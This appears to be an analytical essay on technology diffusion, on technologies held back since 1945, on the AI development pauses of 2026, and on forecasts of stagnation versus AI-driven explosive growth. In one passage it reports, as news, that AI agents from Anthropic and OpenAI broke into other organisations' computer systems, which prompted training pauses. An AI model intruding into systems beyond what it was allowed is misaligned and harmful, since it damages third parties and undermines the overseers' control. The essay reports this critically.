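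Firms have been slower to adopt AI. In the US Census Bureau's regular survey, the share of businesses reporting that they use AI rose from 18 per cent in November 2025 to 22 per cent in July 2026 on the same question, according to figures in the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026) and the economist Alex Tabarrok's *AI and Employment* (2026). If every firm eventually adopts AI, this implies an r of about 0.38 a year and a climb from 10 to 90 per cent in about 12 years, compared with 31 years for electric motors.

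Two surveys eight months apart are a weak basis for this calculation. If each figure were wrong by one percentage point, the rise could take anywhere from 8 to 23 years. We also don't know what share of firms will eventually use AI. And a firm counts as a user whether it has rebuilt its business around AI or has one employee who drafts letters with it, much as a factory owner in 1900 could count as a user of electricity if he had only replaced his steam engine with an electric motor.

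Large firms have gone further. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that 40 per cent of companies with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, up from 27 per cent a year earlier. But the share of respondents who reported any effect on operating profit stayed at 37 per cent, though these are managers' own judgements and a small effect on profit is hard to detect.

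Programming provides better evidence, because researchers can count what programmers do and what they finish. Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent, with no matching rise in downloads. MIT Sloan reported the study in September 2026 under the title *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*

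One would expect this gap if writing code is only part of making software. Suppose a release takes 100 hours, of which 36 go on writing code. If AI makes that part 2.8 times as fast, it takes 13 hours and the whole release takes 77, so the team can produce 30 per cent more releases. This is only an illustration, because the study measured activity rather than hours. A spinner with a jenny had the same problem when she still had to card her cotton by hand. The flat downloads suggest a further limit, since people may have no use for more programs even when developers can make them.

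### Whether AI will spread like earlier technologies

In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy over decades, as electricity did. According to a review in Jotwell, they distinguish between inventing a model, building useful products with it, and the spread of those products. A company can release a better language model in a few months, but somebody then has to build a legal research tool with it and persuade law firms to change how they work.

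*AI as Normal Technology* predicts delays at each step. Narayanan's slides of the same name stress the gap between models and products, since tests of a model don't show whether a product based on it is useful. The essay's example is a hospital program for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The program had seemed accurate to its makers, but when outside researchers checked it in use, it missed two-thirds of cases and raised many false alarms. Hospitals therefore have good reason to test such a program slowly.

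Narayanan and Kapoor also warn against confusing access with use. In August 2024, about 40 per cent of American adults had used generative AI, but it assisted with only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. Models have improved a great deal since then, so the estimate of working hours is out of date, but the distinction still holds, as the gap between code and finished software shows.

*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to them, argues that gradual effects wouldn't make AI a normal technology. A change can arrive slowly and still differ in kind from earlier ones, so evidence of slow diffusion can't settle what AI will eventually do. This is right, but it doesn't count against their forecast of the pace. Scott Alexander and his co-authors at the AI Futures Project dispute that forecast in *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025). They point out that many doctors already consult general-purpose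 chatbots without waiting for their hospitals to approve a special product.

Forty years is probably too long as a default forecast. Comin and colleagues found that countries had caught up with one another three times as fast in technologies developed since 1925 as in older ones, and judging by the Census figures, firms seem to be taking up AI faster than factories took up electric motors. But individual doctors using a chatbot is an early form of use, and the big gains from electricity came only when owners rebuilt their factories.

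AI might also help remove this delay. Unlike a motor, which could not redesign the factory around it, an AI agent may be able to rewrite a firm's software, train its staff or draft new procedures, as well as speed up the development of AI itself. That could shorten the delay considerably where firms don't know how to reorganise, as in the early French mills. It would help less where customers don't want more of the product, or where a firm needs the agreement of people who have reasons to refuse, as the Bombay spinners did.

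## Technologies held back since 1945

Rich countries also turn down technologies they know how to build. Italians voted against nuclear power in 1987, a year after the Chernobyl accident, and by 1990 Italy had shut all four of its nuclear plants. France, next door, gets about 70 per cent of its electricity from nuclear power. Italy's engineers had the same knowledge as France's, so lack of means can't explain the difference.

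AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI may develop, collects such cases to learn whether people could hold back AI too. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* looks for situations where somebody could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but passed it up because of harms that would mostly have fallen on others. Jeffrey Heninger studied three cases, and Rick Korzekwa summarised them in 2023 in AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*

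| Technology | Heninger's estimate of the value forgone | Who held it back | How |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | Billions or tens of billions of dollars a year in some countries, and thousands of lives or more | Voters, governments and regulators, under pressure from protesters | Bans, closures and costly safety rules |
| Geoengineering | $1–10 trillion a year worldwide by mid-century | Climate scientists and environmental groups | A taboo on research, little funding, campaigns against experiments |
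| Human challenge trials | Trillions of dollars and at least hundreds of thousands of lives in the Covid-19 pandemic | Ethics boards and regulators | Slow or cautious approval |

### How solid the estimates are

Heninger's nuclear study, AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), starts from a cost of $150 per megawatt-hour for electricity from a new American plant. Construction accounts for about 80 per cent of that, and South Korea builds plants for roughly a quarter of the American price. At Korean construction costs, the electricity would cost

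150 × (0.2 + 0.8/4) = $60 per megawatt-hour

Heninger assumes that nuclear electricity is about $20 per megawatt-hour cheaper than electricity from coal. If nuclear plants replaced coal for a fifth of American electricity, or 800 million megawatt-hours a year, they would save $16 billion and prevent about 20,000 deaths from air pollution each year. If they replaced natural gas instead, they would save almost no money and prevent about 2,000 deaths. American utilities have been switching from coal to gas since 2010, so the gas figures are probably closer to what the country gives up now.

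In the early 1960s, local protesters stopped a nuclear plant at Bodega Bay in California, and their movement spread. Opponents never won a national ban in the United States, but regulators then added safety rules, sometimes while plants were half built, until utilities stopped ordering new ones. Heninger isn't sure whether activists planned this or regulators had no reason to care about cost. In Germany, the government openly decided to abandon nuclear power after the Fukushima accident of 2011. Heninger cites a study that found closing half of Germany's plants cost $3.4 billion a year, counting climate damage, and caused 1,100 extra deaths a year, while avoiding only $0.2 billion in waste and accident risk.

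Heninger studied a form of geoengineering that involves spraying fine particles into the stratosphere to reflect sunlight. In a second study, which AI Impacts published under the same title, he estimates that this would cost $1–10 billion a year, a thousandth of the global benefit. But most of that benefit would go to countries that hadn't paid for it. He thinks a large country acting alone would gain about $10 billion a year. A coastal city could protect itself for the same money or less by building sea walls.

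Before 2006, scientists published only one or two papers a year on geoengineering. The Nobel-winning chemist Paul Crutzen then broke the taboo with an article calling for research, and by 2009 they were publishing more than 50 a year. Outdoor experiments remained much harder to carry out. According to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Solar Radiation Modification (SRM) Primer*, Harvard researchers started planning a small release of chalk-like particles in 2015 and gave up in 2024. The same year, the city council of Alameda, California, halted a test that sprayed sea salt to brighten clouds.

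Heninger considers the risks of geoengineering much smaller than those of unchecked warming. Nobody can be sure of this without more research. If a country sprayed for decades and then had to stop, temperatures would rise quickly. A government that declines may therefore have reasonably judged that $10 billion a year is not worth the risk.

Challenge trials are the weakest of the three cases. In an ordinary vaccine trial, researchers vaccinate thousands of people and wait to see who falls ill. In a challenge trial, they deliberately infect a small number of volunteers, which gives an answer in about two months. In AI Impacts' *Vaccine challenge trials* (2023), Heninger argues that review boards get the blame when a study goes wrong but little credit when it saves lives, so they err on the side of caution. He estimates that challenge trials could have brought Covid-19 vaccines forward by two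 months. Assuming the pandemic's harm was spread evenly over time, that would have saved about 100,000 American lives. Comparing death rates before and after vaccination gives an estimate of only 20,000.

The two months depend on having everything ready by July 2020. Researchers must first grow the virus to medical standards and find a safe dose, which Heninger says takes at least eight months. Had they started in March, they would have finished in November at the earliest, the month when Pfizer and Moderna announced the results of their ordinary trials. *Risk, benefit, and social value in Covid-19 human challenge studies* (Rosenheck, 2022) adds that the leading vaccine makers themselves decided against challenge trials. The American government was already paying for large trials and early manufacturing, and so many people were catching the virus that ordinary trials gave quick answers. So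 this looks more like a "no payoff" case than a blocked one. Ethics boards haven't ruled out the method either. Lindert, Mann and colleagues (2025) used it to test a flu vaccine in *Human Challenge Trial of a Nucleoside-Modified Messenger Ribonucleic Acid Influenza Vaccine*.

### How blocking use slows development

Korzekwa argues that people who stop others from using a technology also stop it from improving. Manufacturers usually find cheaper ways to make a product as they make more of it. Economists often describe this with the formula

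cost = constant × (total capacity built so far)^b

The learning rate, 1 − 2^b, is the share by which the cost falls each time total capacity doubles. Lang (2017), in *Nuclear power learning and deployment rates*, calculated it for seven countries. In the United States it was 23 per cent until the late 1960s, when construction had started on a total of about 32 gigawatts of nuclear capacity worldwide. After that it was minus 94 per cent, so costs nearly doubled with each doubling of capacity. The table applies both rates to a plant that costs $1,000 per kilowatt, before interest, at the turning point.

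| Capacity started worldwide (gigawatts) | Cost per kilowatt if the early trend had continued | Cost per kilowatt on the later trend |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| 64 | $770 | $1,940 |
| 128 | $593 | $3,764 |
| 256 | $457 | $7,301 |

Lang calculates that if the early trends had lasted until 2015, nuclear power could have cost about a tenth of what it did, and could have prevented up to 9.5 million deaths by replacing coal and gas. This is far too optimistic. South Korea, where costs kept falling, still pays $2,000–3,000 per kilowatt, whereas Lang projects $349 for the United States.

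His early trend is also doubtful. He used costs from *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus, 2016). Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2017) object in *A reply to "Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors"* that these costs include misleading figures for early experimental and demonstration reactors. Small prototypes cost a lot per kilowatt, so a trend that starts with them falls steeply even if builders learn little.

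American plants begun in the late 1970s cost nine times as much as those begun ten years earlier, according to the think tank IFP. A lack of practice also can't explain most of this increase, because ordering fewer plants should only make costs fall more slowly or level off. Changing rules were part of the reason. Pielke reports in *Can America Build Nuclear Again?* that reactors under construction during the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, ended up with a median cost 2.8 times that of earlier ones, because builders had to redesign and redo finished work. But costs were already rising before the accident.

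In *Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction*, Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues (2020) found that American nuclear plants did not get cheaper with practice, even when builders repeated a design. For three of the four standard designs they examined, the first plant was the cheapest. They attributed about 30 per cent of the rise in the cost of the containment building, the steel and concrete shell around the reactor, directly to safety staff interrupting the work. Poor management mattered as well. Craft workers were unproductive for three-quarters of their scheduled hours, mainly because they lacked tools or materials, got in each other's way or had clashing schedules.

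China has kept building reactors, and its construction costs have generally fallen. In *Breaking the Cost Escalation Curse on Nuclear Power*, Liu attributes this mainly to Chinese firms replacing foreign suppliers, and finds little evidence that repetition alone lowered costs. But domestic suppliers need steady orders to stay in business, and American suppliers lost theirs. Blocking therefore probably slowed the development of nuclear power, though by much less than Lang's projection implies.

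Geoengineering is a clearer example, because campaigners have stopped even small experiments. Governments won't use a method whose risks they don't understand, and opponents cite the same lack of understanding as a reason to block research into it.

### Maas's list and the electric car

Three cases can't show how often people hold back useful technologies. The legal scholar Matthijs Maas has been compiling a much longer list of delays, refusals and abandoned projects. In an online comment, Maas said the list had "about 160 candidate cases", many of which needed further analysis.

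*Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) gives examples of technologies held back since 1945. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union gave up radiological weapons, which would have scattered radioactive dust. Governments considered or started between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. A Soviet committee cancelled an early computer network. Nobody built the bomb planned by the physicist Edward Teller, which would have been 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima.

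Some of the older examples are weak. Maas lists a 250-year Tokugawa ban on firearms, although the Japanese never gave up their guns. He also includes John Kay's flying shuttle, which nobody is known to have considered and rejected before 1733.

Many other cases may simply have had no payoff. Around 1900, electric cars sold about as well as petrol cars in the United States. Maas attributes the decline of electric cars to culture, arguing that buyers came to see petrol cars as more masculine and better suited to touring. But a touring car has to carry its energy. A kilogram of petrol contains about 12 kilowatt-hours, so even an engine that wasted 85 per cent of it delivered 1.8 kilowatt-hours. A kilogram of lead battery stored perhaps 0.03, a sixtieth of what the engine delivered. Drivers could also carry spare petrol into the countryside, where few places had electricity.

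Businesses kept using electric vehicles for short delivery rounds after private buyers had rejected electric cars, and British dairies ran electric milk floats for most of the twentieth century. This suggests that the cars' image was not the main reason buyers rejected them. Fashion may have sped up the decline, and steadier sales might have encouraged better batteries. But battery makers had other customers, including telephone companies and navies, and still took most of a century to produce a battery that suited a long-distance car.

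Maas has a fair reply to the general objection. Historians often assume that a state dropped a weapon because it would never have worked, when officials may have worried about the risks or about breaking a treaty. Abandoned projects also leave fewer records than finished ones, so his list probably misses some real cases of restraint as well as including false ones. We can therefore learn little from its length alone about how common restraint is.

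### When restraint has lasted

Korzekwa has a similar doubt about his own group's cases, because it isn't clear to him who could have captured the value of these technologies, or whether the temptation was closer to $10 billion or $1 trillion. A power company that replaces coal with nuclear power earns nothing from the lives it saves. He is also unsure whether Pfizer or Moderna would have profited from releasing a vaccine earlier, since demand would have remained two months later. Heninger thinks either company could have made billions more. If Korzekwa is right, nobody could have kept enough of the gain for these technologies to count as available.

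Restraint is therefore more likely to last when a technology offers little private gain. It also helps if only a few people need to agree. Climate scientists are a small community, and for decades they kept geoengineering out of the journals without any law. But restraint in such a community depends heavily on its most respected members, and Crutzen broke the taboo with one article.

Refusing a technology is easier to enforce when it requires large, visible facilities. Nobody can secretly build a commercial nuclear power station, but the Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty against biological weapons and then ran a huge hidden programme to develop them. Shared norms matter too. Korzekwa thinks a drug company that infected volunteers in defiance of regulators would have lost its standing in medicine and perhaps gone out of business. Norms often stop at borders, however, as they did between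 Italy and France. A country can still refuse nuclear power when its neighbour accepts it, because it can import electricity. Refusing weapons is harder because, as Dafoe argues about competition, a rival's decision puts pressure on everyone else.

None of the three AI Impacts cases looks like the political replacement effect, because no government risked losing power to a class of reactor owners. Politicians in democracies had more to fear from voters if they allowed the technology.

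### Nuclear power and geoengineering in 2026

Restraint on nuclear power has weakened since private companies found a use for it. Liu describes support from both American parties, French plans for six more plants, and interest from technology companies that need electricity for AI data centres. Microsoft backed a plan to reopen a reactor at Three Mile Island. Belgium repealed its phase-out law in 2025. But Germany closed its last reactors in April 2023, and Taiwan closed its last one in 2025. Guerra and Khlaaf point out that developing a new plant often takes ten to twenty years, so a country can't quickly undo a long refusal to build.

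Geoengineering has moved in the same direction, though no country has used it. Physics Today's *The urgent need for research governance of solar geoengineering* describes a shift from "long-standing taboo" to broader inquiry, as warming worsens and governments do too little to cut emissions. In 2025 a British government agency announced about £57 million for a research programme that includes small outdoor experiments. Chalmin (2026), who opposes geoengineering, warns fellow campaigners in *Geoengineering the stratosphere* that research funding is "increasing massively".

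### The AI pauses of 2026

People who want to slow AI development now talk of pacing the frontier, a phrase that was the title of an open letter in July 2026. In September Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, published an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*. According to the news agency ANI, he proposed that AI companies host outside evaluators, that the industry coordinate its pace of progress, and that governments cooperate. Anthropic committed to hosting evaluators without waiting for others. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed with the essay and promised to match that commitment. According to ETV Bharat, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that the industry didn't need to slow down.

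Anthropic and OpenAI had already paused some work after their AI agents broke into other organisations' computer systems. OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it had stopped part of its training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a pause of several weeks in its riskier training exercises. In late September OpenAI announced a wider pause covering its most capable models. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI would resume training only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards.

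The US president, Donald Trump, refused to slow AI development. CBS News quoted him as saying that the country was "not going to be putting on brakes", and on 29 September he vowed never to "stifle" AI. The same day, he and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside auditors. The United States and China had agreed a few days earlier to hold talks on AI, but neither agreement obliges a company to stop training a model.

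AI meets some of the conditions for lasting restraint. Only a few companies can train the most advanced models, and they do it in data centres that are hard to hide. But Korzekwa warned in 2023 that an outsider may not be able to tell whether a data centre is training an AI or updating a search engine. Evaluators working inside the companies could tell the difference, but only where they are let in.

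AI does not meet the condition of weak private gain at all. Korzekwa put annual funding for AI at about $100 billion in 2023. In 2026, according to Tom's Hardware, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon planned capital spending of about $725 billion, much of it for AI. Maas noted that restraint is easier when a project has no profitable uses along the way, but AI companies can sell each model while they work on the next.

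The companies don't share a strong norm either. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. On 30 September, within a week of OpenAI's wider pause, Google announced a new frontier model.

The pauses may not count as resisted temptations in AI Impacts' sense. A company whose agents break into other people's computers can face lawsuits, investigations and lost customers, so it has selfish reasons to pause until it can control them. This is like shutting down a nuclear reactor to repair it, whereas Italians gave up reactors that still worked.

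## Forecasts of stagnation and of a new takeoff

In *The Future of Humanity*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009) proposed the "technological completion conjecture", which holds that unless people effectively stop developing science and technology, they will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could give them. Consistent with this, several countries that turned away from nuclear power are reconsidering it, and scientists now openly study geoengineering after decades of avoiding it.

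Bostrom's reason is that a neglected technology gets easier to develop while people work on other things. Somebody may reach the same capability by an indirect route, or instruments and understanding may improve until even a tiny effort is enough. He accepts that the conjecture could be false, because a physically possible technology might be too hard to develop, however long people tried. A society may also have a capability and not use it, as when Italy closed its nuclear reactors.

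The conjecture gives no dates, so it is consistent even with the more than five thousand years that weavers went without a flying shuttle before Kay made one. It also applies only if people keep developing technology, so it doesn't address the worry that they might stop, or slow down so much that they might as well have stopped, which is what concerns a forecaster of stagnation.

Bostrom doubts that humanity will permanently stop advancing because people lose the desire to advance. Anyone who predicts this has to explain how enough people would come to feel that way, how the decision to stop would bind every country and underground group, and how it would last for tens of thousands of years. The cause also can't be something that would itself transform human life, such as mind-control technology. He still thinks a very stable government with extensive surveillance powers might keep things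 as they are for a long time.

These are good objections to a permanent halt but have little force against a long one. The Ming ban on private voyages lasted almost two centuries despite the smugglers. Someone forecasting the next hundred years can't rule out a stall of that length just because it would eventually end.

### Harder ideas and fewer people

Progress could also fade without anybody choosing to stop it. The philosopher William MacAskill makes this case in *What We Owe the Future* (2022), where he asks whether modern growth will fade as earlier periods of growth did. He relies partly on a 2020 paper by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, which found that the United States had about 23 times as much research effort as in the 1930s. Productivity was growing no faster, so each researcher was adding much less to growth.

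Rich countries have made up for this by employing more researchers. They can't do so for ever, because the share of people in research has a limit and the United Nations expects world population to peak in the 2080s at a little over 10 billion. MacAskill thinks one society that kept growing would be enough to end a stall, but that a stall could last a long time if the whole world shared one culture. He also worries that people might get stuck at a point where they can make terrible weapons but can't defend themselves against them.

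The economist Charles Jones worked out what a shrinking population would do in *The End of Economic Growth?* (2022). He used a version of the equation for new ideas. If the population shrinks by a fixed percentage every year, the number of ideas still to come is finite, and technology approaches a ceiling. Let g be the present growth rate of technology and m the rate at which the population shrinks. Then

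ceiling / present level = (1 + (1 − φ)g/(λm))^(1/(1 − φ))

As before, φ measures how past discoveries affect the search for new ones, and λ measures how much additional people contribute to it. The table shows the highest level technology could ever reach, as a multiple of today's, if it now grows by 1 per cent a year and λ is 1.

| φ | Population shrinks by 0.5% a year | Population shrinks by 1% a year |
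|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 4.0 | 2.3 |
| 0 | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| −2 | 1.9 | 1.6 |

The bottom row is close to what Bloom and colleagues estimated for the American economy. On those figures, technology would never become twice as good as it is now. If the population stayed constant instead, progress would slow, but technology would improve without limit.

Jones's model also shows how much Bostrom's conjecture depends on the word "effectively". The researchers in the model never decide to stop, but their number falls every year, and some capabilities are never reached.

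The evidence for low birth rates is strong. Women in most rich countries, and in China, have fewer than the roughly 2.1 children each needed to keep the population steady. But Jones's ceiling depends on births staying low for centuries, and nobody has data on that. Groups that keep having large families could become a larger part of the population. Countries could also recruit more researchers from the people they have. If the population shrank by 0.5 per cent a year, doubling the share of people in research would keep the number of researchers above today's level for about 139 years.

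### Civilisations that burn out

The astrobiologists Michael Wong and Stuart Bartlett think every advanced civilisation that survives might stagnate. According to Live Science's *Why have aliens never visited Earth?*, they propose that civilisations either collapse from "burnout" or give up growth for a steady state. Either outcome would explain why astronomers have found no sign of a civilisation that spans the galaxy.

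Wong and Bartlett start from research on cities. When a city's population doubles, measures such as patents and total wages tend to somewhat more than double, to perhaps 2.2 times their earlier level. If this extra output makes the city grow, growth speeds up until the city runs short of resources. A major innovation can postpone the crisis, but the larger city reaches the next crisis sooner. Wong and Bartlett suggest that a whole planet could become like one connected city, in which crises eventually come faster than innovations.

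The pattern in city output is reasonably well established, but the rest is a long extrapolation. Cities grow largely because people move in from elsewhere, which a planet can't rely on, and nobody has watched a city go through the whole sequence ending in collapse. The lack of visible aliens is weak support because it is also what we would see if no aliens existed.

Wong and Bartlett's examples of "mini-awakenings" include the 1982 whaling moratorium, the ban on chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, and the cut in nuclear warheads from 70,000 to fewer than 14,000. In each case governments restricted something harmful while their economies kept growing. These cases are evidence that people can restrain a particular technology, but not that they would give up growth. Wong and Bartlett call their proposal a hypothesis.

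### Growth modes and a date for infinity

Other writers have used the long record of growth to predict a new takeoff. In *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000), the economist Robin Hanson fitted DeLong's estimates of world output with three periods of steady growth, each much faster than the one before.

| Growth mode | Time for world output to double | Speed compared with previous mode |
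|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | |
| Farming | 909 years | 246 times |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 144 times |

If a new mode were faster than industry by a similar factor, the world economy would double every 9 to 16 days. In each earlier mode, output grew a few hundredfold before the next mode began, so Hanson thought a new mode might appear within about a century. He said the data suggested this only "weakly".

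The forecast is very sensitive to the doubling time assumed for industry. In Hanson's model, that time eventually approaches 6.3 years, but world output has never doubled that fast. Bostrom puts the actual doubling time at about 20 years. Industrial growth would then be only 45 times as fast as growth under farming, and another speedup of that size would give a doubling time of more than five months.

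The jump in growth at the start of farming is also uncertain. In 2016, Zahid, Robinson and Kelly used radiocarbon dates to estimate that the forager population of Wyoming and Colorado grew by about 0.04 per cent a year over several thousand years, about the same rate as early farming populations elsewhere. If those foragers were typical, farming supported far more people without raising their long-run growth rate, and Hanson has one transition to extrapolate from instead of two.

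David Roodman used a single accelerating curve instead of separate modes. In *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), written for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, he fitted a model to estimates of world output since 10,000 BC. The model includes random shocks, so it gives a range of futures. Without the shocks, and leaving out a minor term, it says that

growth rate = sY^B

where Y is world output, s is a constant and B is above zero. Output then becomes infinite after 1/(B × present growth rate) years. If B is 1/2 and output now grows by 3 per cent a year, this takes 67 years. The first doubling takes 19.5 years, the second 13.8 and the third 9.8, and an endless series of ever shorter doublings fits into the time that is left.

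Roodman's median date for infinite output was 2047. This is earlier than the date in this example largely because his fitted curve puts today's growth above its actual rate. He didn't think output could become infinite, but he took the result as a sign that the economy is unstable over long periods. He also found that the economy could collapse if production used up natural resources.

A similar forecast has already failed. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted an accelerating curve to world population that reached infinity on Friday 13 November 2026. Koppl and colleagues think von Foerster's team was serious about the approximate date, though the choice of day was a joke. The table compares the curve with the actual population.

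| Year | Von Foerster's curve (billions) | Actual population (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.9 |

Fifteen years after the forecast, population was above the predicted curve, so anyone who checked then would have had good reason to trust the forecast. But parents were already having fewer children, and by 2026 there were only about 8.3 billion people.

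### Garfinkel's objections

Ben Garfinkel, then a researcher at Oxford, examined this kind of forecast in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020). His first objection is that figures for the ancient world are guesses, so a good fit to them is weak evidence of how growth behaved.

He also doubts that growth accelerated smoothly. Much of the apparent acceleration comes from the last few centuries, and without them it is hard to show that larger populations steadily produced faster growth. The record is equally consistent with slow, uneven growth for thousands of years, followed by a jump with the industrial revolution. In that case the jump needs its own explanation, and we can't predict when the next one will come by fitting a curve through the record.

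Kremer's defence is that random errors in the population figures are too small to create the acceleration. This makes it likely that growth was faster in modern times than in ancient ones, but not that the change was smooth. Garfinkel's criticism is therefore strong against Roodman's date. It is weaker against the possibility of another takeoff, as he recognised, because if growth occasionally jumps, it could jump again.

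### Machines in place of people

Tom Davidson, who also worked at Open Philanthropy, made an argument that depends much less on ancient data. New ideas had once made it possible to feed more people, who then found more ideas. Von Foerster's curve failed because richer parents stopped having more children, which broke this loop. In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021), Davidson argued that AI could restore the loop, because a richer economy could buy more machines to do research however many children people had.

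Suppose a machine does as much research as a person and always costs the same amount of output. The table shows what happens when technology doubles, using the same equation for new ideas with λ = 1. All quantities start at 1.

| Who does the work | Researchers | Growth rate of technology if φ = 0 | Growth rate if φ = −2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A constant number of people do everything | 1 | 1/2 | 1/8 |
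| Machines do the research, people do the rest | 2 | 1 | 1/4 |
| Machines do everything | 8 | 4 | 1 |

In the middle row, the same workers produce twice as much, so a fixed share of output buys twice as many machine researchers. This is just enough to keep growth constant if φ is 0. Growth would accelerate only if φ + λ were above 1.

The loop is much stronger in the bottom row, where machines produce the output that buys more machines. People keep adding machines until another one would not pay for itself, so the number of machines grows like the population of a Malthusian economy. The bottom row therefore matches the earlier example in which landowners receive a third of output.

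Machines can also multiply much faster than people. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) cite an estimate that the stock of AI chips more than triples every year.

Davidson called growth of at least 30 per cent a year "explosive". At 30 per cent, output doubles about every 2.6 years. That is far slower than in Hanson's next mode but faster than in any large country so far. The bottom row of the table also assumes that machines can do every job and that only land is fixed. If some necessary job still needs people, and their number stays the same, output can't grow like this for long.

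### Bottlenecks and Thorstad's case

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) gives five reasons to doubt that self-improving AI will soon become vastly more intelligent than people. He thinks that such an extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence, that good ideas become harder to find, that one bottleneck can slow the whole process, that physical limits will interfere, and that intelligence grows much more slowly than the computing power behind it.

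Thorstad uses drug research to illustrate how ideas become harder to find. A billion dollars, adjusted for inflation, paid for more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s but less than one in the 2000s. He compares research to fishing in a pond where the easiest fish are caught first. Replacing the fisherman with a machine doesn't put those fish back, but it might allow for many more fishermen, which is Davidson's point. Thorstad acknowledges that Davidson and Roodman already account for ideas becoming harder to find, so this objection alone doesn't refute their models.

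The point about bottlenecks is harder to answer. If AI makes 90% of a job ten times as fast and can't help with the rest, the whole job goes about five times as fast. Even if it makes that 90% a thousand times as fast, the whole job still goes less than ten times as fast. New ideas often don't help with the slow part. Engineers who have designed a better chip still need a factory to make it, and a researcher with a thousand ideas for training an AI still needs enough computers to test them.

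Past societies got around some bottlenecks. Britain ran short of land for firewood and burned coal instead. Cunningham and colleagues describe how AI companies could do something similar, because better AI brings in more revenue, which they can spend on more chips and data. But this takes longer than improving software, because people have to build the factories and power stations.

Thorstad supports the last of his reasons with chess and Go, where exponential increases in computing power have produced only steady gains in players' ratings. But the gains are only steady when measured in rating points. A chess player who gains 400 points multiplies the odds of beating a given opponent by about ten, so a steady rise in rating is an exponential rise in the odds of winning. Thorstad can reply that people who predict an intelligence explosion should say which scale matters and why, and he is right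 that they often haven't.

He also argues against a narrower claim than Davidson's, that intelligence will grow by several factors of ten at an accelerating rate, and says that weaker economic claims deserve serious consideration. Growth of 30 per cent a year would not need such an extreme increase in intelligence. His best general warning is that it is impossible to tell from the early part of a growth curve how long the acceleration will last. Von Foerster's forecast, which he also cites, is a good example.

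### Whether AI is speeding up AI research

By 2026 researchers could look for the first part of Davidson's loop directly. AI researchers often call it recursive self-improvement, but they disagree about what the term means. Cunningham and colleagues ask instead whether better AI would be enough to keep speeding up AI progress if the number of researchers and the supply of computing power stopped growing.

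They measure AI ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that the research group Epoch AI calculates from many tests. Their estimate follows a small improvement round the loop:

- Research effort rises by 1 per cent. This eventually makes AI training about 1 per cent more efficient, because efficiency and effort have both roughly tripled each year.
- Training that is 1 per cent more efficient produces AI that scores about 0.065 points higher.
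- The better AI makes researchers more productive. If each extra point adds 15 per cent to research effort, 0.065 points add about 1 per cent, and the loop has replaced the original push.

Above 15 per cent per point, progress accelerates because each trip round the loop adds more than the last, while below that the effect fades. Cunningham and colleagues estimate the figure at about 9 per cent. At that level, each trip adds about 0.6 times as much as the one before, so the loop amplifies an improvement to a little over twice its original size but can't keep progress accelerating. They conclude that the feedback is "not currently strong enough", though it seems to be getting stronger.

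The 9 per cent comes from comparing two Anthropic models. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025. Studies of the earlier period did not clearly show that AI made engineers any faster, but Anthropic's staff later said it made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain spread over 16 points is about 9 per cent a point. Cunningham and colleagues think the staff very probably exaggerated. Technical workers surveyed by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, and a twofold gain would be only about 4 per cent a point.

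The 15 per cent threshold is no more certain, because it depends on how fast training efficiency and research effort are growing, and estimates of efficiency growth vary widely. Only the first row of the table is a published result. The other rows use the same formula with different growth rates.

| Yearly growth in training efficiency | Yearly growth in research effort | Gain per point needed for acceleration |
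|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 3 times | 15% |
| 10 times | 3 times | 7% |
| 3 times | 5 times | 23% |

Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate of tenfold growth in efficiency, counting all kinds of improvement. If that is right and effort only tripled, a gain of 9 per cent would already be enough. But OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing used for internal coding with AI had grown 100-fold in six months, which suggests that effort is now growing faster. Two of the economists, who work at METR, call their calibration "very loose" in a 2026 note for the organisation and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

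Their average of 9 per cent may also hide a recent change. In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research Claude does. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the work, up from less than 1 per cent in February, meaning that it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude did none of the measured work without people. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* reports that more than 30,000 agents were working in the company at any one time in August.

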